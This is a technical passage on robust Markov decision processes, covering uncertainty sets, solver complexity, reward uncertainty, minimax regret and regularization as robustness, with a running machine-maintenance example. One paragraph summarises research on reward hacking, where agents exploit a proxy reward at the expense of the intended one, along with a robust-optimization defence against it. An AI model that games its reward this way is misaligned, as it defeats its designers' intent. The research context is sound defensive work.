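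The KL ball also excludes any transition that is impossible under $\bar P$, since the divergence is infinite if $P$ gives probability to a state where $\bar P$ gives none. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this restriction as a reason to prefer sets based on the cost of moving probability between states.

The restriction can determine which policy is robust. A KL ball of radius 0.154 around each action of the machine allows running to cause a breakdown with probability up to 0.30, but maintenance never causes one, so maintenance is the robust choice. An L1 ball of radius 0.4 allows the same 0.30 for running, but it also allows a maintained machine to break with probability up to 0.2. Always maintaining is then worth only $0.8/0.118=6.78$ in the worst case, so running, at 7.874, is the robust choice. An owner who is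 certain that maintenance is safe should use an uncertainty set that excludes breakdowns under maintenance.

### Sharing a budget between actions

Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, study s-rectangular sets in which the deviations of all the actions in a state sum to at most a budget $\kappa$. Planning for such a set involves solving a max-min problem in every state, which is slow with general-purpose solvers.

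Their method first reverses the order of play, which a minimax theorem permits for a convex set. Nature now chooses transition probabilities to minimize the value of the best action. The algorithm picks a trial value $\theta$ and computes, for each action, the smallest change in probabilities that brings the action's value down to $\theta$ or less. Suppose there are two actions, the smallest changes are 0.10 and 0.15, and the budget for total change is 0.30. The changes add up to 0.25, which is within the budget, so the state's robust value is at most $\theta$, and the algorithm tries a lower value. If the total had exceeded the budget, it would try a higher one. Finding the smallest change for a single action is much easier than solving the original problem.

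For $S$ states and $A$ actions per state, one ordinary Bellman update takes on the order of $S^2A$ operations. Ignoring factors that depend on the required accuracy, Ho and colleagues compute the robust update in $S^2A\log S$ operations for weighted L1 sets, where the best earlier bound was $S^3A\log S$. KL sets take $S^2A\log A$, and weighted L2 sets take $S^3A$.

They also measured how long robust value iteration takes to converge. The random test problems had 10 to 100 states, and each action could lead to 30% of them. The discount factor was 0.99, and the L1 radius was 0.1. The test set also included fifteen standard benchmarks. The comparison covered three commercial solvers and an older specialized algorithm, the homotopy method. All programs ran on a single processor thread. The table gives times in seconds for L1 sets, with Gurobi representing the commercial solvers.

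| Problem | Ho and colleagues | Homotopy method | Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10 states, 10 actions | 0.32 | 0.11 | 9.35 |
| Random, 100 states, 100 actions | 103.71 | 4,240.86 | 32,160.25 |
| Blackjack | 77.78 | 30.41 | 1,061.72 |
| Taxi | 560.31 | 31.23 | 10,059.20 |

The new method was faster than the commercial solvers in every test, usually by a factor of ten or more. It was also about 41 times faster than the homotopy method on the largest random problem, but the homotopy method was faster on all fifteen benchmarks, by a factor of 18 on Taxi. Only the random problems therefore support the conclusion that the homotopy method scales worse. The homotopy method works only for L1 sets, not KL or L2 sets.

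The optimal policy for an s-rectangular uncertainty set may have to randomize, but rarely among many actions. Grand-Clément proves that the number of actions it needs in a state is at most one more than the dimension of the uncertainty set for that state. If a single unknown number determines all the transition probabilities in a state, two actions are enough.

### Exact solutions and their cost

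Value iteration only approximates the solution, but an ordinary MDP can also be solved exactly as a linear program that minimizes the sum of the values subject to $v(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)v(s')$ for every action. In the robust version, $P$ is also unknown, so the constraint multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown values and is no longer linear. Reversing the inequality removes these products, but then only one action in each state has to satisfy the constraint, and the planner does not know which.

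For a fixed deterministic policy and an (s,a)-rectangular set, the second difficulty disappears. In *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, Suilen and Pérez (2026) can therefore compute the policy's robust value with one linear program of moderate size if linear inequalities describe the set. So deciding whether some policy guarantees a given return is in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. For s-rectangular sets, they prove only that a polynomial amount of memory is enough to decide this, which may still take an unreasonable amount of time.

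The same paper shows that an efficient algorithm for solving robust MDPs with any discount factor would also solve parity games efficiently. Parity games are two-player games on graphs, and no polynomial-time algorithm for them is known. Suilen and Pérez also apply robust planning outside decision-making, to compute a bisimulation metric, which measures how differently two states of an MDP behave. They express this computation as a robust MDP and solve it with policy iteration, which is faster than the usual method.

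*Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) presents a single linear program that gives the exact optimal values and all optimal stationary policies when the uncertainty sets are (s,a)-rectangular and described by linear inequalities. The program encodes many rounds of robust policy iteration as constraints, with a separate copy of the variables for each round. Weights in the objective force the solver to settle the early rounds before the later ones.

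The number of rounds depends on $T_\gamma$, the smallest whole number $k$ for which $\gamma^k<(1-\gamma)/2$. $T_\gamma$ is 29 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 528 for 0.99. For the machine, which has three state-action pairs, the program contains 88 policy evaluations, whereas policy iteration needed two. The construction matters mainly for theory, because any advance in linear programming also applies to these robust MDPs.

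The number $T_\gamma$ also limits how long policy iteration can run. Zhong and Ye show that every $T_\gamma$ updates permanently eliminate at least one suboptimal action. If the discount factor is fixed and the number of rounds needed to evaluate a policy also has a polynomial limit, the whole algorithm is strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in the size of the model and does not depend on how many digits its numbers have. For L1 balls and intervals, evaluation has such a limit because the worst distribution Nature can choose depends only on how the next states rank by value, so it changes only when the ranking does.

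Earlier in 2026, *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* established such a result for sets that limit the largest change in any single probability. With $K$ state-action pairs, the previous bound for these sets and for L1 balls was of order $K(S^6\log^2 S+KS)$. Zhong and Ye reduce it to $(K-S+1)(S^4+KS)$ and extend it to general intervals. They also obtain bounds for weighted L1 sets and for Wasserstein sets, which limit how much probability moves between states and how far, but there the leading term grows with $S^7$. These are upper bounds, so they do not predict typical running times.

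The results have three limits. If the uncertainty set can be any polyhedron, a strongly polynomial algorithm for robust planning would yield one for general linear programming, and whether one exists is a famous open problem. If the discount factor is part of the input, the link to parity games applies. An s-rectangular set sometimes requires irrational probabilities, which a linear program with rational coefficients cannot produce.

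### Without discounting

All these methods slow down as the discount factor approaches 1. When the objective is long-run average reward, there is no discounting and the contraction argument fails, because adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to the operator's output. Value estimates then grow without limit, so the planner must instead track differences in value between states.

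Using average reward instead of discounted reward can also change the decision. If the machine breaks with probability $p$ whenever its owner runs it, it works for a fraction $1/(1+p)$ of the time and earns that much per step. At $p=0.30$ this is 0.769, compared with 0.8 for maintenance. Maintenance becomes the better choice above $p=0.25$ instead of 0.278, because a breakdown reduces the total slightly more when the owner does not discount the step that follows it.

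### Choosing the size of the set

A planner who estimates transition probabilities from records can choose a set that contains the true ones with a stated probability. Suppose the owner has run the machine $n$ times and it broke in 10% of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true breakdown probability lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the estimate with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 95% confidence and 50 runs, the margin is 0.192 and the upper limit is 0.292, so the owner should maintain. After 100 runs with the same breakdown rate, the margin is 0.136, the upper limit is 0.236, and the robust choice is to run. The best estimate never changed, and the extra data changed the decision only by shrinking the set.

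For more than two possible next states, Ho and colleagues point to similar bounds on the L1 distance. A standard version gives the radius

$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2^S}{\delta}}$$

for one state-action pair. To cover all $SA$ pairs at once, one replaces $\delta$ by $\delta/(SA)$. With 100 states, 10 actions and 1,000 observations of every pair, or a million observations in all, the radius for 95% confidence is still 0.40. Nature may therefore move a fifth of the probability to the worst state, for every action in every state.

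The same inequality gives a simple bound on how much data robust planning needs. Suppose that the planner wants to guard against a fixed L1 radius around the true nominal model, can sample every pair $n$ times, and receives rewards between 0 and 1. Values then differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the estimated centre of each ball is off by an L1 distance $e$, each inner minimum is off by at most $e/(2(1-\gamma))$. Over all future steps, the error in the robust value is at most $\gamma e/(2(1-\gamma)^2)$. Since $e$ shrinks like $\sqrt{S/n}$, the total number of samples that ensures an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ is of order

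$$\frac{S^2A}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error takes four times as much data, and raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 10,000. A more careful analysis can lower it.

The calculation assumes a simulator that the planner can query for any state and action. Zhong and Ye distinguish this setting from learning from a fixed dataset and from learning through interaction. A fixed dataset is harder to work with because it may contain few examples of the actions a robust policy would take.

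More data reduces only some kinds of uncertainty. If a robot trains in a simulator and then works in a real building, even perfect knowledge of the simulator does not remove the difference between them. The radius of the uncertainty set has to come from engineering knowledge or from tests under changed conditions, because a statistical confidence level for the simulator does not apply to the building.

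### The charge of excessive caution

Robust planning has a reputation for giving up too much return, and the machine example shows why. With breakdown probabilities from 0.05 to 0.30, maintenance is better than always running only in the top 9% of the interval. Choosing maintenance raises the worst-case return by 0.126 but lowers the return at the best estimate by 1.174. If the owner considered every probability in the interval equally likely, always running would return 8.67 on average, compared with 8 for maintenance.

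One reply is that the average requires a probability distribution over models, and the owner may have no good reason to consider them equally likely. The owner also has one machine with one true breakdown probability, so good returns under other probabilities do not make up for a bad return under the true one. This reply is strongest where a bad outcome is ruinous, but it is weak for this machine because the worst-case return from running it is only slightly below the return from maintenance.

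Other responses accept the criticism that robust policies are too cautious and change the uncertainty set. A confidence region that covers every state-action pair at once, as in the example with a million observations, can be far larger than the errors that matter for the decision. Ho and colleagues argue that sharing one uncertainty budget across the actions in a state limits the caution and typically leads to better policies when the set comes from data. Suilen and Pérez agree that such sets are less conservative but note that they make the computation harder.

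A better uncertainty set does not entirely remove the problem, because the max-min criterion ignores how a policy performs outside its worst model, however unlikely that model is. Comparing each candidate policy's robust value with its return under the nominal model at least shows the tradeoff. In the machine example, many owners would prefer to run the machine.

### Approximations with neural networks

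The algorithms described so far keep a separate value for every state. A robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states, so practitioners represent the policy and the values with neural networks and search for bad transitions approximately. In most of this work, an adversary changes the environment, the agent's actions, or a learned model of the transitions during training. Domain randomization, a common alternative, varies the simulator at random, but it optimizes average rather than worst-case performance. Other methods replace the inner minimization with a penalty.

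Herremans and colleagues add the adversary only after training. Ordinary training gives their agent a policy, a value network and a model that predicts the next state. At each step after deployment, the agent uses the model to look several steps ahead. A few gradient descent updates shift each predicted state, within a fixed radius, towards states with a lower learned value. The agent then picks the action with the best predicted return under these shifts.

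Looking one step ahead in this way is equivalent to applying the robust Bellman operator once. Longer predictions cannot be interpreted as applications of the operator, because the value network estimates values for the ordinary environment, not the worst one. They also risk letting the shifts lead the model into situations where it predicts badly, so the agent keeps several models and cuts a prediction short when they disagree.

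The tests used two simulated robots, an arm that reaches for a target (Reacher) and a single leg that hops (Hopper). The authors trained each agent from five random seeds and averaged each trained policy's performance over 20 episodes. They changed the arm's damping and gear ratio, and the leg's torso mass and friction, first one at a time and then two together. The added planning reduced the performance loss in all these cases.

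In many cases, planning improved performance only when it included the adversarial shifts, but for the arm, planning without them produced a large part of the improvement. In one test on the arm, planning without the check on model disagreement did worse than the original policy. Performance also depended on the size of the set. When the torso mass changed, the hopping robot did well at radius settings from 0.045 to 0.075 but worse at 0.12.

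Five seeds and two fairly simple robots are limited evidence, and Herremans and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no formal guarantee. Gradient descent may miss the worst shift, the learned model may be wrong outside its training data, and the value network gives only an estimate. The predicted return is therefore not a guaranteed lower bound, even if the real environment lies inside the chosen set.

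## Planning with uncertain rewards

When the transition probabilities are known and only the rewards are uncertain, a planner can solve the robust problem without assuming a rectangular set. The problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\langle\mu^\pi,r\rangle,$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the set of possible reward functions and $\mu^\pi$ is the occupancy measure of policy $\pi$. The problem is easier than with uncertain transitions because Nature can no longer change the visits, only what each visit pays, and the return is linear in the reward.

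McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003), describe a robot that must cross a mapped building while an opponent watches through hidden sensors. The robot knows how it moves, but the cost of each position depends on where the opponent has put the sensors. One sensor can cover many positions, so moving it changes the costs of many states together. A rectangular uncertainty set would ignore this dependence and let the opponent watch every position at once.

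The return of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards, so its worst case is easy to find. The planner solves a system of linear equations for the visits, then minimizes a linear function over $\mathcal R$. If linear inequalities describe $\mathcal R$, this takes polynomial time, even when they link the rewards of different states. The same task is NP-hard in general when the transition probabilities are uncertain and linked across states.

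Policies that remember the past also do no better than stationary ones. Their visits satisfy the same flow constraints as those of any other policy, so for each one, some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure and the same return under every reward function. Grand-Clément concludes that a stationary policy is optimal whenever $\mathcal R$ is compact, meaning closed and bounded. If $\mathcal R$ is also convex, max-min equals min-max, because the return is linear in the visits for fixed rewards and in the rewards for fixed visits.

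The robust Bellman operator remains too cautious for linked rewards. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* that the operator converges to the value for the s-rectangular extension of $\mathcal R$, which can be much larger than $\mathcal R$ when there are many states. The best policy can also still depend on the starting state. For example, if the takings are the uncertain quantity in the street vendor's problem, the vendor should toss a coin in town only if the day might have begun at the beach.

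### The linear program over visits

Suppose that $\mathcal R$ contains $K$ reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_K$. The planner can then choose the visits directly, together with a number $t$ that is a lower bound on the return:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{t,\,\mu}\quad & t\\
\text{subject to}\quad & t\le\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r_i(s,a) && \text{for } i=1,\dots,K,\\
& \sum_a\mu(s',a)=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,\mu(s,a) && \text{for every } s',\\
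& \mu(s,a)\ge 0 && \text{for every } s,a.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line of constraints keeps $t$ at or below the return under each reward function. The others are the flow constraints of an ordinary MDP, and the optimal visits determine the policy as before.

Suppose that running the machine earns 1 and maintaining it earns 0.6 under one reward function, and that the amounts are swapped under the other. Let $x$ and $y$ be the discounted visits to "working, run" and "working, maintain". A broken machine earns nothing and accounts for $0.09x$ discounted visits, so the flow constraints reduce to $0.109x+0.1y=1$. The program maximizes the smaller of $x+0.6y$ and $0.6x+y$. The optimum is $x=y=4.785$, which guarantees a discounted reward of 7.656. The owner achieves this by tossing a fair coin each time the machine is working. Always running guarantees only 5.505, and always maintaining guarantees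 6.

A bounded polyhedron $\mathcal R=\{r: Ar\le b\}$ contains infinitely many reward functions, but linear programming duality turns Nature's minimization into a maximization:

$$\min_{Ar\le b}\langle\mu,r\rangle=\max_{z}\{-b^\top z : A^\top z=-\mu,\; z\ge0\}.$$

The planner can now choose $\mu$ and $z$ together in one linear program. For other convex sets, the same step usually gives a convex program.

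The linear program can be slow to solve when there are many states and reward functions. McMahan and colleagues avoid solving it in full by keeping a short list of routes and a short list of sensor placements. They repeatedly solve the small game between the two lists, then add the best route against the current mix of placements and the placement that is worst for the robot given the current mix of routes. When neither list grows, the solution is optimal for the full problem. On a grid of 94 by 79 cells with 136 possible placements, this took 10.5 seconds, against 2,835 seconds for the linear program, which was slower partly because its solver ran short of memory. On their laser-tag map, the robot does best by choosing randomly among several routes, and the opponent by choosing randomly among sensor placements.

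### Randomizing, and seeing the rewards

Grand-Clément's simplest example has one state and two actions. One action always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, but the planner does not know which is which. Always taking the same action guarantees nothing. If the planner takes the first action with probability $x$, the worst-case return is

$$\frac{\min\{x,\,1-x\}}{1-\gamma},$$

which is highest at $x=\frac12$. With a discount factor of 0.9, a fair coin toss at every step guarantees 5.

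An agent that sees its rewards can do better. It tosses the coin once to choose its first action and observes the reward. If the reward is 1, it repeats that action forever. Otherwise, it switches permanently to the other action. The first step gives $\frac12$ on average and the later steps add $0.9/(1-0.9)=9$, so the worst-case return rises from 5 to 9.5.

This is consistent with the result that memory does not help, because a history is usually defined to include only states and actions. In the game with two doors, the next state revealed which door was good, but here the state never changes and only the reward provides that information.

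Seeing the rewards raises the guarantee only when $\mathcal R$ is not convex. Suppose that every mixture of the two reward functions is also possible. One mixture gives both actions a reward of $\frac12$, so every policy earns 5 and observing the rewards does not help. Observation does not help for any other compact convex set either, because max-min equals min-max. Some reward function in $\mathcal R$ therefore limits even a planner who knows it to the max-min value, and an agent that learns the rewards as it acts cannot do better than that planner.

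For a finite set of reward functions, the linear program above gives the same answer with or without the mixtures, because a linear function reaches its minimum over the mixtures at one of the original reward functions. Its guarantee therefore still holds for an agent that sees its rewards, but that agent may be able to do far better. Finding the better policy is difficult in general because, as McMahan and colleagues point out, the unknown cost function becomes a hidden state that the agent must infer, and such problems have no comparably fast solution. The agent loses nothing by ignoring observations if it cannot make any or can no longer act on them, as when a robot discovers a sensor only after being caught.

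### Equal errors in every reward

Suppose that each reward may differ from its estimate $r_0(s,a)$ by at most $e$. Whatever the policy, Nature does the most damage by lowering every reward by $e$. All policies have the same total of discounted visits, so the worst-case return is

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\langle\mu^\pi,r\rangle=\langle\mu^\pi,r_0\rangle-\frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The loss is the same for every policy, so the robust policy is the nominal one however large $e$ is. Gadot and colleagues derive this loss as a special case of a formula for reward errors of limited total size.

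With $e=0.1$, running the machine is the robust choice because its worst-case return is 8.174, while that of maintaining it is 7. The uncertainty set also includes rewards of 0.9 for running, 0.9 for maintaining and 0 for a broken machine, under which running returns 8.257 and maintaining returns 9. A robust policy therefore need not stay optimal for every reward in the set. Max-min planning still selects running because it compares each policy's own worst case, and these worst cases occur under different rewards. The stability radius instead measures how large the reward error can be while the nominal policy stays optimal.

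The result holds only when every reward has the same possible error. If running's reward may be off by 0.3 and the other rewards are exact, running guarantees only 6.422, and maintenance becomes the robust choice. The result also requires the total number of visits to be the same under every policy. In an undiscounted problem that ends at a goal, a longer route incurs more uncertain costs, so raising every cost by the same amount favours shorter routes.

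If the reward set limits the combined error over all state-action pairs, planning for the worst case adds a penalty that depends on how a policy distributes its visits. A reward set can also describe a particular kind of error. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studies agents that score well on a proxy reward while doing badly on the intended one. Its set contains every reward function that has a fixed mean, a fixed variance and a chosen correlation with the proxy over the state-action pairs that a reference policy visits. The fixed variance makes the set non-convex, but this doesn't make the calculation harder, because the return is linear in the reward and is therefore lowest where the variance is as large as allowed. Liu and colleagues find the worst reward in closed form.

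In five test environments, the robust policies had higher worst-case returns than policies from an earlier method, which optimizes one fixed proxy and penalizes leaving the reference policy's usual states. The guarantee covers only policies that stay within the state-action pairs the reference policy visits. The correlation doesn't limit rewards elsewhere, so rewards there can be arbitrarily bad. The guarantee also assumes that the true reward has the chosen correlation with the proxy. A designer who cannot observe the true reward has to judge this by other means.

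### Uncertain rewards and uncertain transitions

If both rewards and transitions are uncertain, Nature can again change how often each state is visited, and the usual methods require the uncertainty set to be rectangular across states, for rewards as well as transitions. The planner can therefore no longer exploit links between rewards in different states, as it could when the transitions were known.

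If all rewards have the same error bound $e$ and Nature can choose rewards and transitions independently, the reward errors lower every policy's robust value by $e/(1-\gamma)$. This is because the discounted visits sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$ under any transition probabilities. Suppose running the machine can cause a breakdown with probability up to 0.3 and $e=0.1$. The reward errors then lower the robust value of running from 7.874 to 6.874 and that of maintaining from 8 to 7, so maintenance is still the robust choice.

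A new difficulty appears when the reward depends on the next state, because the expected reward for an action then multiplies uncertain probabilities by uncertain rewards. Grand-Clément gives an example in which an action either leaves the process where it is or moves it to a second state. In one model the process never moves and earns 0, and in the other it always moves and earns 1 for moving. If the models are mixed with weight $\lambda$ on the second, the process moves with probability $\lambda$ and earns $\lambda$ for moving, so the expected reward is $\lambda^2$.

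The original set is a line segment between two models, so it is convex. The corresponding pairs of expected reward and moving probability, $(\lambda^2,\lambda)$, form a curve, which is not a convex set. Halfway between the models, the pair is $(\frac14,\frac12)$, but a convex set containing the pairs for both models would also contain $(\frac12,\frac12)$. A planner who checks only that the original set is convex can therefore wrongly assume that the results for convex s-rectangular sets apply.

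The loss of convexity can make even a fixed policy hard to evaluate. Grand-Clément proves this with the clique problem, which asks for the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to each other. In the MDP constructed for the proof, the process moves from its starting state to one of the points, and Nature chooses the probability $x$ of moving to each. The reward for moving to a point is minus the total probability of its neighbours. The expected reward is lowest when Nature spreads the probability evenly over a largest clique. If that clique has $k$ points, the expected reward is $-1+1/k$, so computing the worst case also gives the size of the largest clique, and finding that size is NP-hard. The uncertainty set in this proof is convex, s-rectangular and described by linear constraints, so the evaluation would have been easy if only the transitions were uncertain.

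The problem disappears if rewards do not depend on the next state, as most papers on joint uncertainty assume. It also disappears if Nature chooses rewards and transitions independently from sets that are each (s,a)-rectangular and compact. In that case an optimal policy can be deterministic, and the sets need not be convex. Zhong and Ye avoid the problem by defining their sets in terms of expected rewards. Their exact linear program allows linear constraints between the expected reward of a state-action pair and its transition probabilities.

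### Minimax regret

Max-min planning can also be too cautious about uncertain rewards. Suppose running the machine earns between 0.85 and 1.5, while maintaining it earns exactly 0.8. Running guarantees 7.798, slightly less than the 8 from maintenance, so max-min planning selects maintenance. If running actually earns 1.5, the owner loses 5.761 by following this plan. Always running the machine would never lose more than 0.202 compared with the better policy.

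Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, minimize this worst-case loss instead:

$$\min_{\mu}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\Big[\max_{\nu}\langle\nu,r\rangle-\langle\mu,r\rangle\Big],$$

where $\mu$ and $\nu$ range over all occupancy measures. The loss in brackets is the regret of a fixed policy if $r$ is the true reward function, and has nothing to do with the regret that a learner accumulates during training. In the example, the minimax-regret policy runs a working machine about 96% of the time and has a maximum regret of 0.195.

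Minimax regret is less cautious than maximizing worst-case return because regret is low under a reward function for which every policy does badly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) reports a related problem from training agents in mazes, where an adversary that minimized return mostly chose mazes that no agent could solve.

Minimizing the maximum regret lowers the worst-case return. With equal errors of 0.1 in all the machine's rewards, the minimax-regret policy runs the working machine about 78% of the time. Its maximum regret is 0.655, compared with 0.826 for always running, but its worst-case return is 7.932 instead of 8.174. An owner who must meet a fixed payment therefore has reason to prefer always running.

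Computing a minimax-regret policy is easy when there are finitely many possible reward functions. The planner finds the best return under each one, then uses a linear program to minimize the largest shortfall, or regret. When the possible reward functions form a polyhedron, the problem is NP-hard, a result that *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) cites from earlier work by Xu and Mannor. Finding the largest regret then requires choosing both a reward function and a competing policy, and the regret contains the product of the two. Regan and Boutilier therefore start with a few such pairs, find the best policy against them, search for the pair that gives this policy the most regret, add it to the set, and repeat. Oh and Kim speed up a different approach, which first lists every policy that is optimal for some possible reward function. Their algorithm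 divides the reward set into regions, each with its own optimal policy, and moves from each region to its neighbours. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of these policies, but that number can be very large.

Regan and Boutilier also use regret to decide which rewards to ask a user about. Each question asks whether one reward is above the midpoint of its possible range. The program picks rewards with wide ranges that matter to the current policy or its strongest competitor. In 20 random MDPs with 50 uncertain rewards each, the program found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, while about two thirds of the original uncertainty remained. In a server-allocation problem with 900 state-action pairs, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions that covered only 12% of the pairs. These problems were small, and the simulated users always answered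 correctly.

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, allow both rewards and transitions to differ across a finite list of models. They prove that finding the best memoryless deterministic policy is NP-hard in this setting. They then consider a planner who can prepare only a few policies in advance and learns the true model just before acting, as when a rescue team must rehearse its plans before it knows which roads are blocked. In all their benchmarks, adding a second policy reduced the maximum regret more than any later addition, often to nearly zero.

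## Policy regularization as protection against reward changes

Many reinforcement learning programs maximize the reward minus a regularizer, a penalty on the policy that is usually added for practical reasons. Negative entropy, for example, is lowest for a policy that picks all actions equally often, so subtracting it keeps the program trying different actions during training. When only the rewards are uncertain, such a penalty can also replace robust planning. Derman, Geist and Mannor proved in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) that a policy's worst-case return over a reward set equals its nominal return minus a penalty that depends on the set.

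### From a reward set to a penalty

Suppose that the rewards in each state $s$ may differ from the nominal rewards $r_0$ by any vector $x$ in a set $\mathcal R_s$, and that Nature chooses independently in different states. Since the transitions are known, Nature cannot change the visits. It therefore minimizes separately in each state. With $\mu^\pi(s)$ for the discounted visits to state $s$, the worst-case return is

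$$\langle\mu^\pi,r_0\rangle+\sum_s\mu^\pi(s)\min_{x\in\mathcal R_s}\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,x(a)=\langle\mu^\pi,r_0\rangle-\sum_s\mu^\pi(s)\,\sigma_{\mathcal R_s}(-\pi_s),$$

where $\pi_s$ is the vector of action probabilities in $s$, and $\sigma_C(y)=\max_{x\in C}\langle x,y\rangle$ is the support function of a set $C$. The equality only rewrites a minimum as the negative of a maximum. The policy pays the penalty once per visit, so a planner can subtract it in every Bellman update and has no inner minimization left to solve.

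If $\mathcal R_s$ is an L2 ball of radius $\alpha$, the worst-case reward change points opposite to $\pi_s$, and the penalty is $\alpha\|\pi_s\|_2$. The norm is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and $1/\sqrt A$ for one that chooses uniformly among $A$ actions, so the penalty favours randomizing. For a ball in another norm, the penalty uses the dual of that norm.

### The machine with an L2 ball

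Let the two rewards for a working machine, 1 for running and 0.8 for maintaining, vary together within an L2 ball of radius $\alpha$. If the owner runs a working machine with probability $x$, the worst-case return is

$$\frac{0.8+0.2x-\alpha\sqrt{x^2+(1-x)^2}}{0.1+0.009x}.$$

The numerator is the expected reward per visit minus the penalty. Dividing by the denominator multiplies this by the discounted number of visits to the working state.

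Up to a radius of 0.128, the robust policy always runs. Against that policy, Nature subtracts all of $\alpha$ from the reward for running and leaves the reward for maintaining at 0.8. Running then guarantees $(1-\alpha)/0.109$, which stays above 8, the nominal value of always maintaining, until $\alpha$ reaches 0.128. At larger radii, the robust policy includes some maintenance. At $\alpha=0.2$, it runs the working machine about 77% of the time and guarantees 7.42, compared with 7.34 for always running and 6 for always maintaining. Compared with always running, this mixed policy raises the worst-case return by 0.08 but lowers the return at the nominal rewards by 0.26, from 9.17 to 8.92.

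Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, derive a rule that finds such a policy directly. Compute each action's Q-value from its nominal reward and the robust values of the next states. The robust value of the current state is then the number $v$ for which

$$\sum_a\max\{Q(s,a)-v,\,0\}^2=\alpha^2.$$

The optimal policy chooses each action whose Q-value exceeds $v$ with probability proportional to the excess, and never takes the others. For the machine at $\alpha=0.2$, the Q-values are 7.610 for running and 7.477 for maintaining, and $v$ is 7.419. The excesses are 0.191 and 0.058, so the probability of running is $0.191/0.249$, or 77%. Nature subtracts these same amounts from the two rewards, which makes the worst rewards 0.809 and 0.742. Under these rewards, always running and always maintaining both return 7.42.

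The best policy depends on the shape of the ball as well as its size. If each of the two rewards may separately be off by $\alpha$, every policy has the same penalty per visit, and the owner should always run. If $\alpha$ limits the sum of the absolute changes, the penalty is $\alpha$ times the larger of the two action probabilities, and the owner should switch from always running to a fair coin toss as soon as $\alpha$ exceeds 0.128. An owner who adds a penalty has chosen a set of reward errors to protect against, even without deciding which errors are plausible.

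### Reward sets behind standard penalties

*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) also gives the reward sets that correspond to familiar penalties, listed below. Each set contains every reward function that changes the reward of each action $a$ by at least the stated amount. The KL penalty measures the distance from a fixed reference policy $d$, and the Tsallis penalty is an alternative to Shannon's that can give poor actions a probability of exactly zero.

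| Penalty | Formula | Smallest change in the reward of $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Negative Shannon entropy | $\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$ | $\ln\big(1/\pi(a)\big)$ |
| KL divergence from $d$ | $\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\big(\pi(a)/d(a)\big)$ | $\ln\big(d(a)/\pi(a)\big)$ |
| Negative Tsallis entropy | $\frac12\big(\sum_a\pi(a)^2-1\big)$ | $\big(1-\pi(a)\big)/2$ |

All three limits depend on $\pi(a)$, so each policy has its own set of reward functions, whereas ordinary robust planning evaluates all policies on a set fixed in advance. The equivalence guarantees that a trained policy earns at least its regularized value under every reward function in its own set, but not that it is the best policy for that set.

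*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) gives an example in which an agent decides once between an action worth 2 and an action worth 1. With a KL penalty of weight 1 and a uniform reference policy, the best policy takes the first action with probability 0.731, and its regularized value is 1.620. In this policy's set of possible rewards, the first reward can fall by at most 0.380 and the second must rise by at least 0.620. Both rewards have a lower limit of 1.620, so every policy guarantees 1.620 on this set, and the agent gains nothing by randomizing.

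Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derive a larger set for the same penalty. If the penalty has weight $1/\beta$, the reductions $\Delta(a)$ that Nature may make to the rewards in a state must satisfy

$$\sum_a d(a)\,e^{\beta\Delta(a)}\le1.$$

This condition depends on the reference policy and the weight but not on $\pi$. For any policy, the largest expected reduction it permits is exactly the KL penalty, which Nature reaches by setting $\Delta(a)=\frac1\beta\ln\big(\pi(a)/d(a)\big)$. Maximizing reward with a KL penalty therefore solves a max-min problem over a fixed set. The set in Derman and colleagues' work depends on the policy because of how they define it. On the fixed set, always taking the first action guarantees an expected reward of 1.307, choosing by a fair coin guarantees 1.5, and taking the first action with probability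 0.731 guarantees 1.620.

Derman and colleagues object that the larger set can lead to overly cautious policies when the solver is approximate. The exact optimum has the same worst case on both sets, so the larger set extends that lower bound to more reward functions.

The fixed set still excludes the errors that a designer is most likely to fear. Because the exponential function is convex, the condition implies that the average reduction under the reference policy cannot be positive, so if one reward falls, another in the same state must rise. In the example, the first reward can drop by 0.5 only if the second rises by at least 1.05. If the second stays at 1 instead, the policy earns 1.366, well below the floor of 1.620 that holds within the set. The same restriction applies wherever KL penalties are used, including in the training of language models.

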